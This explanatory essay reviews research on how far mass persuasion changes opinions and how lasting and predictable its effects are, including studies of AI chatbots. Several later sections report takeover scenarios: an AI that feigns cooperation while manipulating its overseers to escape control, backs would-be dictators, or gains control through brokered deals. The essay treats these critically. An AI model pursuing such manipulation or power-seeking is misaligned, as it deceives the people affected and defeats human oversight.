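# How predictable and how lasting are the effects of mass persuasion?

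## What mass persuasion is and how its effects are measured

Mass persuasion is the attempt to change what large numbers of people believe or do by sending them messages. Election campaigns, advertisers, governments and news outlets all do this. AI chatbots now give any of them a cheap way to argue with people one at a time.

Scholars have disagreed about the strength of mass persuasion for a century. In 1922, the journalist Walter Lippmann saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders, but by 1960 the common view was that campaigns have "minimal effects" (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009, *Persuasion*). Recent research still reaches conflicting conclusions about whether campaigns persuade more than slightly and whether their effects last or quickly fade (Druckman, 2021, *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*).

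*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that language models change minds in written conversation more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. Yet Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no sign of a matching effect outside studies. AI makes it more important to know whether a politician, a company or a foreign state could gain power by changing many minds, and whether they would know the results in advance. Tadepalli also describes a scenario in which the one seeking power is an AI system that cannot yet act in the world on its own and needs people to act for it.

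### Persuasion and its neighbours

Druckman, following the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, defines persuasion as an intentional and successful effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, where the other person keeps some freedom to refuse. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow define it by the attempt instead, as a message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. A leaflet that changes nobody's mind is therefore not persuasion in O'Keefe's sense, but for DellaVigna and Gentzkow it is persuasion with an effect of zero. This small difference matters for measurement because an accurate average effect has to include the leaflets that failed.

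Neither definition covers coercion, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow also leave out payment. A government that threatens dissenters with prison, or a party that buys votes, can change behaviour without changing opinions. Rulers often combine threats, money and messages, so a fall in open dissent during a propaganda campaign is weak evidence that the propaganda convinced anyone.

Deception is harder to separate from persuasion, because it is one of the ways people persuade. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on evidence and argument, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. It classifies deception, the planting of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon,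 2026) uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

Honest persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and also shames the client's body. Experiments do not separate the two much better. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" because both honest and manipulative passages may change beliefs. The broad sense of persuasion, which includes manipulation, is more useful for studying power, since a vote counts the same whether it was won with a true claim or a false one.

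Mobilization means getting people who already agree to do something about it, such as vote, donate or sign. A campaign can win this way without changing anyone's mind. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, therefore separately estimate the share of the other party's voters who switch and the share of nonvoters who turn out. A voter who switches moves the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one, while a mobilized nonvoter moves it by one. Persuasion and mobilization may also affect different people. When Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had language models argue for real petitions, attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

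### Why researchers randomize

Researchers cannot measure a campaign's effect from its own records alone, because campaigns spend money where the race is close and send canvassers to voters who seem to be wavering. Some of the voters who then support the candidate would have done so anyway. Similarly, a shop that advertises every December will find that sales rise with advertising even if the advertising has no effect, because sales are higher in December anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that studies based on such correlations frequently find large advertising effects, but that the results are difficult to interpret for this reason.

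Audiences also choose which messages they receive. In a 2003 survey that DellaVigna and Kaplan discuss, 33 percent of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, against 22 percent of the whole sample. It is impossible to tell from the survey whether the channel convinced these viewers or whether people inclined to believe the claim preferred the channel.

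Randomization removes the difficulty by letting chance decide who gets the message. With enough people, those who get it and those who don't are alike on average in everything else, including how much they would have changed without the message. Any later difference between the two groups, beyond what chance would produce, is the effect of the message.

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit participants, show them a message or give them a conversation, and question them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, had a language model argue with them for one side, and asked again. The persuasive effect was the difference in average final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The design suits large comparisons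 (theirs covered 76,977 people and 707 issues), and nearly everyone in the treated group receives the message. It therefore measures what a message does once it has someone's attention, but not whether people would have given it their attention without being paid, or whether a rival's reply would have undone the effect a day later. The outcome is also often a stated opinion or intention, which may not match what people do. For example, people report voting more often than voting records show.

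Field experiments randomly vary who receives a message, or when, in everyday settings. In a study that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, a campaign for governor of Texas randomly chose which media markets would get its television and radio ads early and which late. Researchers on voter turnout pick households at random for a visit, then check the public record of who voted, so they don't need self-reports.

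When some people assigned to see a message never see it, the measured effect is diluted and noisier. In an online advertising experiment with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, only 64 percent of the people assigned to see the advertisements saw any. The measured effect therefore combines the strength of the message with its reach. That is a nuisance for someone studying rhetoric, but it is what someone studying mass influence wants to measure. The combined effect can be much smaller than the effect of a message people are assigned to engage with. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla 2026) found that a chatbot which argued only when a topic came up naturally moved attitudes about a tenth as far as one assigned, openly persuasive conversation.

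Detecting small effects also requires very large samples. A researcher needs close to 40,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in support by the usual statistical standard.

Sometimes exposure to a message varies almost at random without a researcher assigning it. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan used the fact that cable companies in neighbouring towns added Fox News in different years. Such natural experiments can draw on actual votes in thousands of towns, but they rely on an argument that the timing was unrelated to local politics, rather than on the random assignment of a true experiment.

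### One result, many numbers

Studies report their effects in several units, and the choice of unit can make the same finding look trivial or alarming. In an invented example, researchers randomly split 2,000 voters into a treated group and a comparison group of 1,000 each. Each treated voter gets an email with a video in favour of a new tax. Half of them watch it, and nobody in the comparison group does. The next day all 2,000 rate their agreement with the tax from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 counts as support. The average score is 44 in the comparison group, with 400 supporters, and 48 in the treated group, with 460 supporters.

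| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, everyone who got the email | 48 − 44 | 4 points |
| Average effect, those who watched | 4 ÷ 0.5 | 8 points |
| Standardized effect (standard deviation 25) | 4 ÷ 25 | 0.16 standard deviations |
| Change in the share of supporters | 46% − 40% | 6 percentage points |
| Same change, those who watched | 6 ÷ 0.5 | 12 percentage points |
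| Persuasion rate | 6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6) | 20 percent |

The video persuaded one in five of the viewers who were open to persuasion, which is the figure an enthusiast might report. A sceptic could describe the same result, just as truthfully, as a shift of four points on a hundred-point scale among the recipients.

The average effect in points counts movement anywhere on the scale. An average of four points can mean that everybody moved by four, or that one person in ten moved by forty and the rest stayed put. Simon compares a ten-point move to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it. The share of people changing sides counts only those who cross the middle, so it includes a voter who goes from 49 to 51 but not one who goes from 20 to 40. It is also a net figure, so sixty new supporters may mean eighty people gained and twenty driven away.

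A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread, and dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different questionnaires. But the result depends on the audience. The same four points would be 0.32 standard deviations in a group whose opinions were half as spread out. Kalla reports the effect of the single overt conversation both as 0.36 standard deviations and as 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about policy.

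The persuasion rate comes from DellaVigna and Kaplan's study of Fox News. It estimates what percentage of the people who received a message, and were not already doing what it urged, changed their behaviour because of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it in this general form:

f = 100 × [y(T) − y(C)] ÷ [e(T) − e(C)] × 1 ÷ [1 − y(0)]

Here y(T) and y(C) are the shares of the treated and comparison groups who adopt the behaviour, e(T) and e(C) are the shares who receive the message, and y(0) is the share who would adopt the behaviour with no message. When y(0) is unknown, researchers usually use y(C) instead. The formula follows from assuming that the adopters in any group are those who would have adopted anyway, plus a fraction f/100 of those who received the message and would not otherwise have adopted. Writing this as an equation for each group and subtracting one equation from the other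 leaves f as the only unknown.

A small change in behavior can imply a high persuasion rate, because the rate divides that change by the share of people exposed and the share who could still be persuaded. DellaVigna and Gentzkow show that a one-percentage-point rise in turnout implies a persuasion rate of 50 percent if only a tenth of the treated group got the mailing and 80 percent of people would have voted anyway. The estimate therefore depends heavily on who counts as exposed. The same shift in votes implies that Fox News convinced 3 to 8 percent of its non-Republican audience under a loose definition of a viewer, and 11 to 28 percent under a strict one.

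Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, showed that a commonly used version of the measure does not, in general, give the persuasion rate of any actual population. In the example above, 20 percent is the correct rate among viewers only if they were as likely as everyone else to support the tax beforehand. If the video had mostly attracted people who already liked the tax, so that 300 of the 500 viewers were existing supporters, the sixty converts would have come from only 200 persuadable viewers. The true rate among viewers would be 30 percent, but the formula would still give 20.

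The persuasion rate separates two reasons for a small average effect. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, point out that a message may move few people because few were left to persuade, or because it failed with most of those who were. In the first case, a campaign might look for a better audience, while in the second it needs a better message. For power, though, the number of people moved matters more than the rate, because a message that converts half of a tiny persuadable group changes very few votes.

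All these figures are uncertain, which tends to be easier to overlook in the larger-looking ones. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the six-point gain in support runs from roughly 2 to 10 points. The corresponding range for the persuasion rate is about 6 to 34 percent.

### How long an effect lasts

Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a stated later date. Suppose the researchers question both groups again after a month and find the treated average 1.6 points above the comparison average. Retention at one month is then 1.6 ÷ 4, or 40 percent, which is close to what Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found for conversations with one language model. The researchers have to question the comparison group again too, because opinion may have drifted for reasons unrelated to the video.

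Retention, the share of an initial effect that remains at follow-up, depends on when the follow-up takes place. If 40 percent remains after a month, the effect could still be fading toward zero or could have settled at a level that holds for years, and only another follow-up can show which. Retention also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A message that keeps 80 percent of a one-point effect leaves 0.8 points, while one that keeps 40 percent of a four-point effect leaves 1.6.

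### What it would mean to predict persuasion

People who call persuasion predictable, or unpredictable, may have any of three things in mind.

One thing to predict is the average effect, or how far a message of a given kind will move a particular audience on average. Past experiments on similar messages can supply a range. The forecast can be good even if nobody knows which individuals will change their minds, much as an insurer can know the accident rate without knowing who will crash.

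Another question is which message will do best. A campaign may know that its advertisements gain about two points on average but not know which of ten scripts to broadcast. This matters little if the scripts all gain between 1.8 and 2.2 points, but if they range from zero to six, choosing blindly gives up much of the possible gain. The ranking also has to hold for the outcome the persuader wants. In the petition experiments of Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for producing signatures.

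The last is the outcome of a whole campaign. In an electorate of one million, a campaign might expect to reach 30 percent of voters, persuade 3 percent of those it reaches, and keep 40 percent of those it persuades until polling day, for a total of 3,600 votes. If the true value of each percentage could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, the total could be anywhere from 450 to 28,800. Reach is probably the least certain of the three. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure varies far more from one piece of content to another than persuasiveness does. The calculation also leaves out rival campaigns, scandals and the economy.

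A persuader needs all of these forecasts to control an outcome. Without knowing the average effect, they cannot say how many people to reach or whether the attempt is worth its cost. If they cannot rank messages, they may spend the whole budget on a script that does nothing or helps the other side. Even with good forecasts of both, they cannot predict the election result if they are guessing how many people the message will reach and how opponents will respond.

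Gaining power does not always require control over the outcome, however. A party that raises its chance of winning from 40 to 55 percent has gained something, even though it may still lose. Someone who would be ruined by losing a particular vote needs far more certainty. A campaign can make up for some lack of foresight by testing its messages as it goes and dropping the ones that fail. But it has to be able to detect those failures, and with groups of 1,000 people, a change in support much smaller than four percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance.

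## The case that persuasion is a usable means to power

Some people who study or build AI think that a good enough persuader could gain power largely by persuading. In its strongest form, their argument runs:

1. Power rests on what people believe and do. Presidents, generals and chief executives get their way only while enough other people go along with them.
2. Some persuaders are better than others, and practice or better tools can improve them.
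3. AI raises the skill, volume and availability of persuasion far above human limits.
4. Small shifts in opinion decide close contests.
5. So whoever commands the best persuader gains power.

Different writers defend different parts of this argument, and each part needs its own kind of evidence.

### What power rests on

The political scientist Richard Neustadt wrote in 1960 that "Presidential power is the power to persuade". Swigger (2020), in *Power vs. Persuasion*, calls this the most famous theory of the American presidency. Presidents cannot simply command Congress, or even their own officials, because both have their own leverage. Neustadt largely used "persuasion" to mean bargaining, in which the president convinces others that their own responsibilities require what he wants.

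Other scholars of the presidency disagree. The White House Transition Project's *Potential of Presidential Leadership* (2020) argues that presidents change policy by recognising and exploiting existing opportunities, and that their success rarely if ever depends on persuasion. Waterman (2024), in *The initiator or responder in chief?*, raises the related puzzle that presidents' power is growing even though persuasion is far harder for them now than in the 1960s.

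If power can grow while persuasion gets harder, it must have sources other than persuasion. A weaker form of the premise still holds: power depends on cooperation, since even an order works only if somebody carries it out. But people also obey out of fear, habit or for pay, and a persuader can exploit this dependence only where changing what people believe changes what they do. Defenders of the premise therefore need cases in which opinion changed first, followed by a change in who held power or what they could do with it.

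### More and better persuaders

Nobody can build a strategy on persuasion if success is mostly luck. The argument therefore needs evidence of skill, meaning that the same persuaders keep doing better than others with similar audiences, and that training or technology improves them further. Human skill may have little room to improve. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, eight hours of coaching raised champion debaters' effect by only about one point on a 100-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. Large improvements, if they are possible, probably have to come from machines.

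AI could improve persuasion in three ways. It could argue better than people do, as it already does in written conversation, and experiments can test this directly. It could also hold more conversations, since a canvasser has one at a time while a language model can have millions. And it could be available whenever someone has a question. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, worry most about the last of these. As people come to rely on AI agents for political information, anyone who gained control of those agents could use that reliance to run a mass persuasion campaign quickly.

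Assessing volume and availability requires different evidence from assessing skill. Volume and availability add little unless messages reach people, so the relevant studies measure whether people outside experiments reply, keep reading and come back.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, an early essay on AI persuasion, predicts that progress will probably be slow rather than sudden, and that defences will improve alongside it. He still expects this progress to make society's collective reasoning worse, though not massively.

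### From an advantage to power

A gain of half a point changes the result of an election only if the candidate would otherwise have lost narrowly. To support the fourth premise, we would need to know how often contests are close enough for a realistic effect to settle them, and whether the effect would last until the decision. The persuader would also benefit from knowing beforehand which contests will be close, because otherwise it must spread its effort over many whose results it can't change.

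*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes two ways influence could become concentrated in a few hands. It could go to the users with the best access to the strongest systems, probably the companies, campaigns and governments that already have the most money. Or, if rivals all have access to the same systems, it could go to the suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. The paper also describes how cheap, skilled persuasion could instead help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer opponents.

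The argument therefore holds only if the best persuader keeps a lead over its rivals in quality, access or reach for long enough to gain power from it. If two parties use the same model to reach the same voters, their efforts may largely cancel out, however persuasive the model is. Evidence that AI beats human debaters doesn't show that anyone would have such a lead, because the rival may have an AI too.

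### Superhuman persuasion

The argument is older than the current evidence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists them as social manipulation, strategy, hacking, technology research, making money and improving the AI's own intelligence. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards actions it wanted. An AI might not need to start with this skill, since one that was good enough at AI research could give itself better social skills.

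Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it greatly exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. A system that beats every individual debater would still fall far short of that, because a society also has rival persuaders, journalists, courts, and people who don't listen. In his scenario, the AI pretends to be cooperative while it prepares. To do this, it may need to fool only the people who could stop it, and it does not need to win over the public.

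The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the enormous power that humans gained from a fairly small increase in brain size. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom compared a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant facing a mouse might be the better comparison. The same doubt applies to persuasion, because being far better at it than anyone else may not bring much power if people's actions depend on other things.

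The heads of AI companies have made similar predictions. Tadepalli quotes an October 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". If Altman is right about the order, persuasion could be among the first dangerous abilities to arrive, while AI systems still depend on people for most other things. In October 2026 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, wrote that many people, perhaps himself included, would be "one-shotted" by "super persuasive super intelligences". The term is video-game slang for being killed by a single hit. EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026) noted that Musk did not define it or give an example of it happening to anyone. Both men know the technology well and have a financial stake in it, but their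 posts are forecasts and offer no evidence about the size of the effect.

Altman later described a different danger in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He worried that AI models might "accidentally take over the world". If everyone talks to the same model, it could subtly convince them all of something without anyone, including the model, intending it. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Altman's scenario could be a serious problem for society, but it is not a means to power in the sense of the five premises, because nobody would choose what people came to believe.

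*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that an AI could gain power by being only slightly better than the best human persuaders, because it could work through people who want power themselves. The essay reasons that since Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon each took control of a country, an AI could back several ambitious people and help one of them do the same. It could also start with the head of an AI company, whose products already reach a huge number of people.

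The essay considers two objections. The first is that power has something like an efficient market. Societies notice when somebody is gaining too much power and push back, so easy routes to it don't stay open for long. The essay replies that this resistance has failed before, especially in crises, and that AI may itself cause a crisis by putting many people out of work. The second objection is that dictators were lucky. The essay grants that most would-be dictators fail, but replies that an AI could wait for its chance, back many candidates and give more help to those who make progress.

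How much this portfolio helps depends on each candidate's odds. Suppose an AI backs 200 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of taking power somewhere. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, it is only about 2 percent. Successful dictators prove that the chance is above zero, but they are little help in judging which of these figures is closer, because most people who tried and failed went unrecorded. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, since some candidates would compete for the same position and the discovery of one plot would put everyone on guard against the rest.

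This version of the case is also harder to test against research on mass persuasion, because an average effect across thousands of strangers is weak evidence of how one powerful person would respond to months of attention from an AI that knew them well. Testing it would require evidence about long relationships with particular people, including people whose colleagues and advisers can warn them.

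### Persuasion as deal-making

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that persuasion doesn't require mind control or even dishonesty. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to convince them that it is in their interest, and this is easiest when it really is, because true evidence is then enough to convince them. So a persuader who wants something should look for actions that benefit both sides, and show the other person why.

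An AI could be much better at honest persuasion than any human. It could know more about what each person wants, consider more possible actions and explain each one in terms that the person cares about. It might also be able to deceive people. Binder concludes that honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and that this bound is likely to be well above human level for sufficiently intelligent models.

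Two people may have little to offer each other, however. Binder's solution is to put the persuader in the middle of a network, like a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares. The firm earns the difference between its buying and selling prices by letting people trade when they want to, without tricking anyone.

Someone in the middle is well placed to arrange deals that others can't make on their own. For example, Ann has a seat on an agriculture committee and wants one on finance, Bob is on finance and wants defence, and Carol is on defence and wants agriculture. No two of them can both get what they want by swapping, but someone who knows what all three want can give each of them the seat they prefer. The number of possible deals also grows much faster than the number of people. Among 100 people there are 4,950 possible two-way swaps and 323,400 possible three-way exchanges.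 Few of those exchanges would suit everyone involved, but a persuader who can search them all will find deals that the participants would have missed.

Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, the future president, as Robert Caro describes him in *Master of the Senate*. When Johnson became the Democrats' leader in the Senate, the job carried almost no formal authority, and the two previous leaders had lost their seats. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades and persuaded senators to swap seats so that more senators got the assignments they wanted. He also learned who needed campaign money, who needed a vote to go a certain way and who only needed to be seen voting a certain way. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they kept dealing with him because he could get them things they wanted.

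Binder argues that an AI could do the same with far more people and use what it gained from each deal to find the next. Once it had a reputation for solving people's problems, more people would come to it and tell it what they wanted.

### Exchange or control?

The lower bound holds only if people believe the evidence. Being able to lie cannot make an honest persuader worse off if its listeners ignore that ability. But a cautious listener who knows that an AI could deceive them may also distrust true evidence, which reduces the AI's honest influence. A long record of good deals might solve this, and Binder expects people to turn to an AI that has one. The bound also applies only to choices where the persuader's and listener's interests overlap, because honest persuasion by itself gives the persuader nothing where they don't.

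That seriously restricts someone seeking power. Johnson could trade a good committee seat for a vote on a bill that a senator cared little about, but he would have had to offer far more for a vote that would end the senator's career, and the senator might have refused any offer. A persuader can make more deals possible by offering more, but people then respond increasingly to the offer rather than to the argument for it. On DellaVigna and Gentzkow's definition, which excludes payment, part of Johnson's influence was not persuasion. The same difficulty applies to Neustadt's bargaining presidents.

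Still, many profitable exchanges can together give an AI control. Binder points out that each person may gain from their own deal yet prefer that the AI not become so powerful, and that anyone who refuses gives up the whole benefit while doing almost nothing to stop the others from accepting. Suppose 1,000 people can each make a deal worth 10 to them, and each deal makes the AI more powerful, which harms each of the 1,000 people by 0.02. Anyone who accepts gains 9.98, whatever the others do. But if everyone accepts, each person gains 10 and loses 20, so they all end up worse off than with no deals, even though every deal was honest and voluntary.

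Whether the persuader ends up in control then depends on whether people can make the same trades with someone else. Senators feared displeasing Johnson because he might withhold future favours, but this threat would have been much weaker if a rival could have arranged the same trades. Binder accepts that competition between AIs could limit how much any one AI gains. But he thinks a slightly better AI might find better deals, use the proceeds to improve its position and eventually leave its competitors behind. Unless that lead does grow, his argument makes a strong case that an AI could profit from exchange, but not that it could gain control.

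Offering people a good deal also changes what a persuader has to predict. The persuader can be fairly confident that they will accept, and does not need an opinion to last for months after a conversation, because the arrangement lasts as long as it suits both sides. But a persuader who depends on such deals is limited to outcomes that enough people will accept, which depends on what those people already want.

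## The case that mass persuasion is weak and hard to control

The sceptical view goes back to a study of the 1940 American presidential election, in which Franklin Roosevelt ran against Wendell Willkie. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed the same 600 or so residents of Erie County, Ohio, during the campaign. *The People's Choice* (1944) reported that only about 8 percent switched from one candidate to the other. The campaign mostly strengthened choices people had already made, or led undecided people to the party that others of their religion and income supported. Many residents got their politics from better-informed acquaintances, whom the researchers called opinion leaders, rather than directly from newspapers or radio.

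In 1960, Joseph Klapper reviewed the research of the previous decades and concluded that mass communication has minimal effects. According to Druckman, this conclusion gave other researchers less reason to study the subject. Klapper thought that the media usually reinforce existing opinions, because family, friends and habit stand between the message and the listener, but that they can have direct effects where those influences are weak.

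The Erie County study had no comparison group that missed the campaign. Its residents may have kept their opinions because the messages were weak, or because two strong campaigns offset each other. Only the second explanation suggests that a persuader without opponents could have changed many opinions.

### Why messages fail

The oldest explanation for why mass persuasion is weak is prior loyalty. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, point out that party attachment often forms early in life and affects how people interpret everything they later hear about politics. People can also resist changing their minds on issues that parties rarely discuss. In an experiment Druckman describes, Stanley and colleagues asked people about five little-discussed issues, such as fracking and drone strikes, and then gave them reasons for their view, against it, or both. Whichever reasons they read,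 people were more likely to keep their original opinion than to change it.

Druckman warns against reading too much into such failures to persuade. People may have been defending a conclusion they liked, may have wanted the truth but already felt sure of it, or may have heard poor arguments. Loyalty also doesn't always block persuasion. Experiments by Guess and Coppock on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty changed people's views regardless of how much the issue mattered to them. Other work by Coppock found that the views of people of different parties, ages and races often move in the same direction by about the same amount. Loyalty may therefore explain people's initial views better than how much a message changes them.

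A message also has to get people's attention, which Simon and Altay call the main bottleneck. The 2024 American elections cost more than $15 billion, and every new advertisement had to compete with other campaign messages and with entertainment. AI can produce more messages, but it doesn't increase the time people have to read them. Simon and Altay accept that extra messages could matter more on subjects people hear very little about.

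People also choose what they hear, which researchers call selective exposure. For example, people who dislike vaccines are much more likely than others to visit anti-vaccine websites, so much of these sites' audience already agrees with them. Simon and Altay note that many conspiracy theorists avoid Wikipedia because they think it is biased, and predict that this group will treat language models the same way.

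Finally, opponents reply, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) raises the possibility that AI-written messages for the two sides of an argument will cancel out. If one party's messages would raise support for a tax by three percentage points and its rival's would lower it by three, a poll would show no change. But a party that silenced its rival would get the full three points. Druckman notes that researchers have rarely studied rival persuaders systematically, so it is hard to say how much of the weakness of campaigns comes from opposing messages.

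### Zaller's model

The political scientist John Zaller combined several of these mechanisms in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people first receive a message, meaning they come across it and understand it. They then accept it unless they notice that it conflicts with their values or loyalties. When people are later asked for their opinion, they draw on whichever considerations come to mind at that moment and answer according to the balance of those considerations.

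Following politics closely makes people more likely to hear a message but less likely to accept one from the other side, because they know enough to recognise where it comes from. People who ignore politics might accept the message, but they seldom hear it. People who follow politics moderately can therefore be the easiest to persuade.

Suppose a governor argues for a road toll, and consider only voters of the opposing party:

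| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it, if received | Accept it, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

One voter who accepts the message now has a reason to support the toll, shorter queues, and two older reasons to oppose it. If a pollster calls just after she has sat in traffic, she may think mainly of the queues and say yes. A month later she may be thinking about her household bills and say no. She has answered honestly both times and still remembers all three reasons.

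A message can change someone's answer by giving them a new consideration or by reminding them of an old one. A change caused by a reminder is likely to disappear when the person starts thinking about something else, which is one reason an effect measured minutes after a message may be a poor predictor of a vote weeks later.

### Vigilance and its limits

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. Part of his argument is evolutionary. If believing others usually harmed listeners, they would have evolved to stop listening, and communication would have died out. Listeners must therefore have ways to protect themselves. They compare a claim with what they already know, judge the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier calls this open vigilance, because these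 checks let people accept good information as well as reject bad information.

Simon and Altay use Mercier's work to explain why mass persuasion sometimes works immediately. When Queen Elizabeth II died, people believed the news because they trust journalists on such matters and the reports agreed. But campaigns that urge people to eat better or stop smoking achieve little compared with making healthy food cheaper or cigarettes more expensive. They also cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false and are more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones.

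Repetition doesn't reliably get past these checks. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, but this effect depends on the source. In one study that Simon and Altay describe, repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less.

People can check an argument only against what they know, which is a difficulty for Mercier. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the models that promoted the theories as more informative. When the researchers told the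 models to use only accurate information, they became far less effective at promoting the theories, which suggests that many participants had accepted false or misleading evidence without noticing.

Other results from the same experiments fit Mercier's account better. Later corrections reversed the rise in belief, and arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes than arguments for them did. Arguments against the theories also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguments for them had little effect on the posts. Participants seem to have been more careful about what they would share than about what they would tentatively believe.

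*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggests another weakness in people's defences against persuasion. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. They were all talking to a language model, but some thought it was a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade something whose opinions they thought were fixed.

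This may not carry over to politics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that argued about immigration while presenting itself as either a human or an AI, and found no difference in persuasive effect. People may defend their views on immigration more readily than their views on exercise, though the two studies differ in other ways too.

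Vigilance therefore seems to protect people best when they know the subject or have good reason to distrust the source. It may protect them less from an assistant that has given them good answers for years. Simon and Altay themselves expect that as language models become more accurate, people will give them more of the trust they give experts.

### Winning arguments without gaining influence

AI can beat champion debaters, so sceptics now have to explain how mass persuasion could be weak. In his September 2026 article, Simon accepts that AI can persuade people and calls this the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

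Simon and Altay add that better content doesn't bring a better reputation. A poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC will have more influence than a polished one shared by a typical social media user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can help that user make a polished video, but it does little to make people trust them.

A company whose chatbot people already use every day has less trouble getting their attention. Even so, the covert chatbot in Kalla's experiment moved support for a policy by only one percentage point in eight weeks. If that result is typical, an audience isn't enough, because the subject must also come up and the persuader must be able to argue its case.

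In another opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to have much influence on election results in the near future but could steadily erode trust in institutions. This would be a serious harm, but it would not necessarily give anyone power, because people who stop trusting their government might not start trusting the persuader.

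Tadepalli, writing in November 2026, gives a similar explanation for what he sees as a lack of AI persuasion in the real world, including in that month's American midterm elections. He calls persuasion in experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have agreed to long conversations full of information and trust the AI by default. A professional canvasser, by contrast, has only a moment to get someone's attention at the door.

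Tadepalli also suspects that people who agree to take part don't hold their beliefs very strongly. That is less certain, because Guess and Coppock found that messages also moved people on issues they thought important, but his argument about attention doesn't depend on it. He limits his claim to direct messages, which excludes other routes to influence, such as an AI that controls what a social media platform recommends. Such an AI would already have people's attention, so his main objection would not apply to it.

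### How good is AI at persuasion overall?

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) doubts that AI is as skilled at persuasion as the experiments suggest. The article, published in October by the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, deceiving people and inventing new ideologies, as well as arguing. Linch compares AI with four levels of ability: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and a level beyond any human. His best guess is that current AI is between the median person and the median professional.

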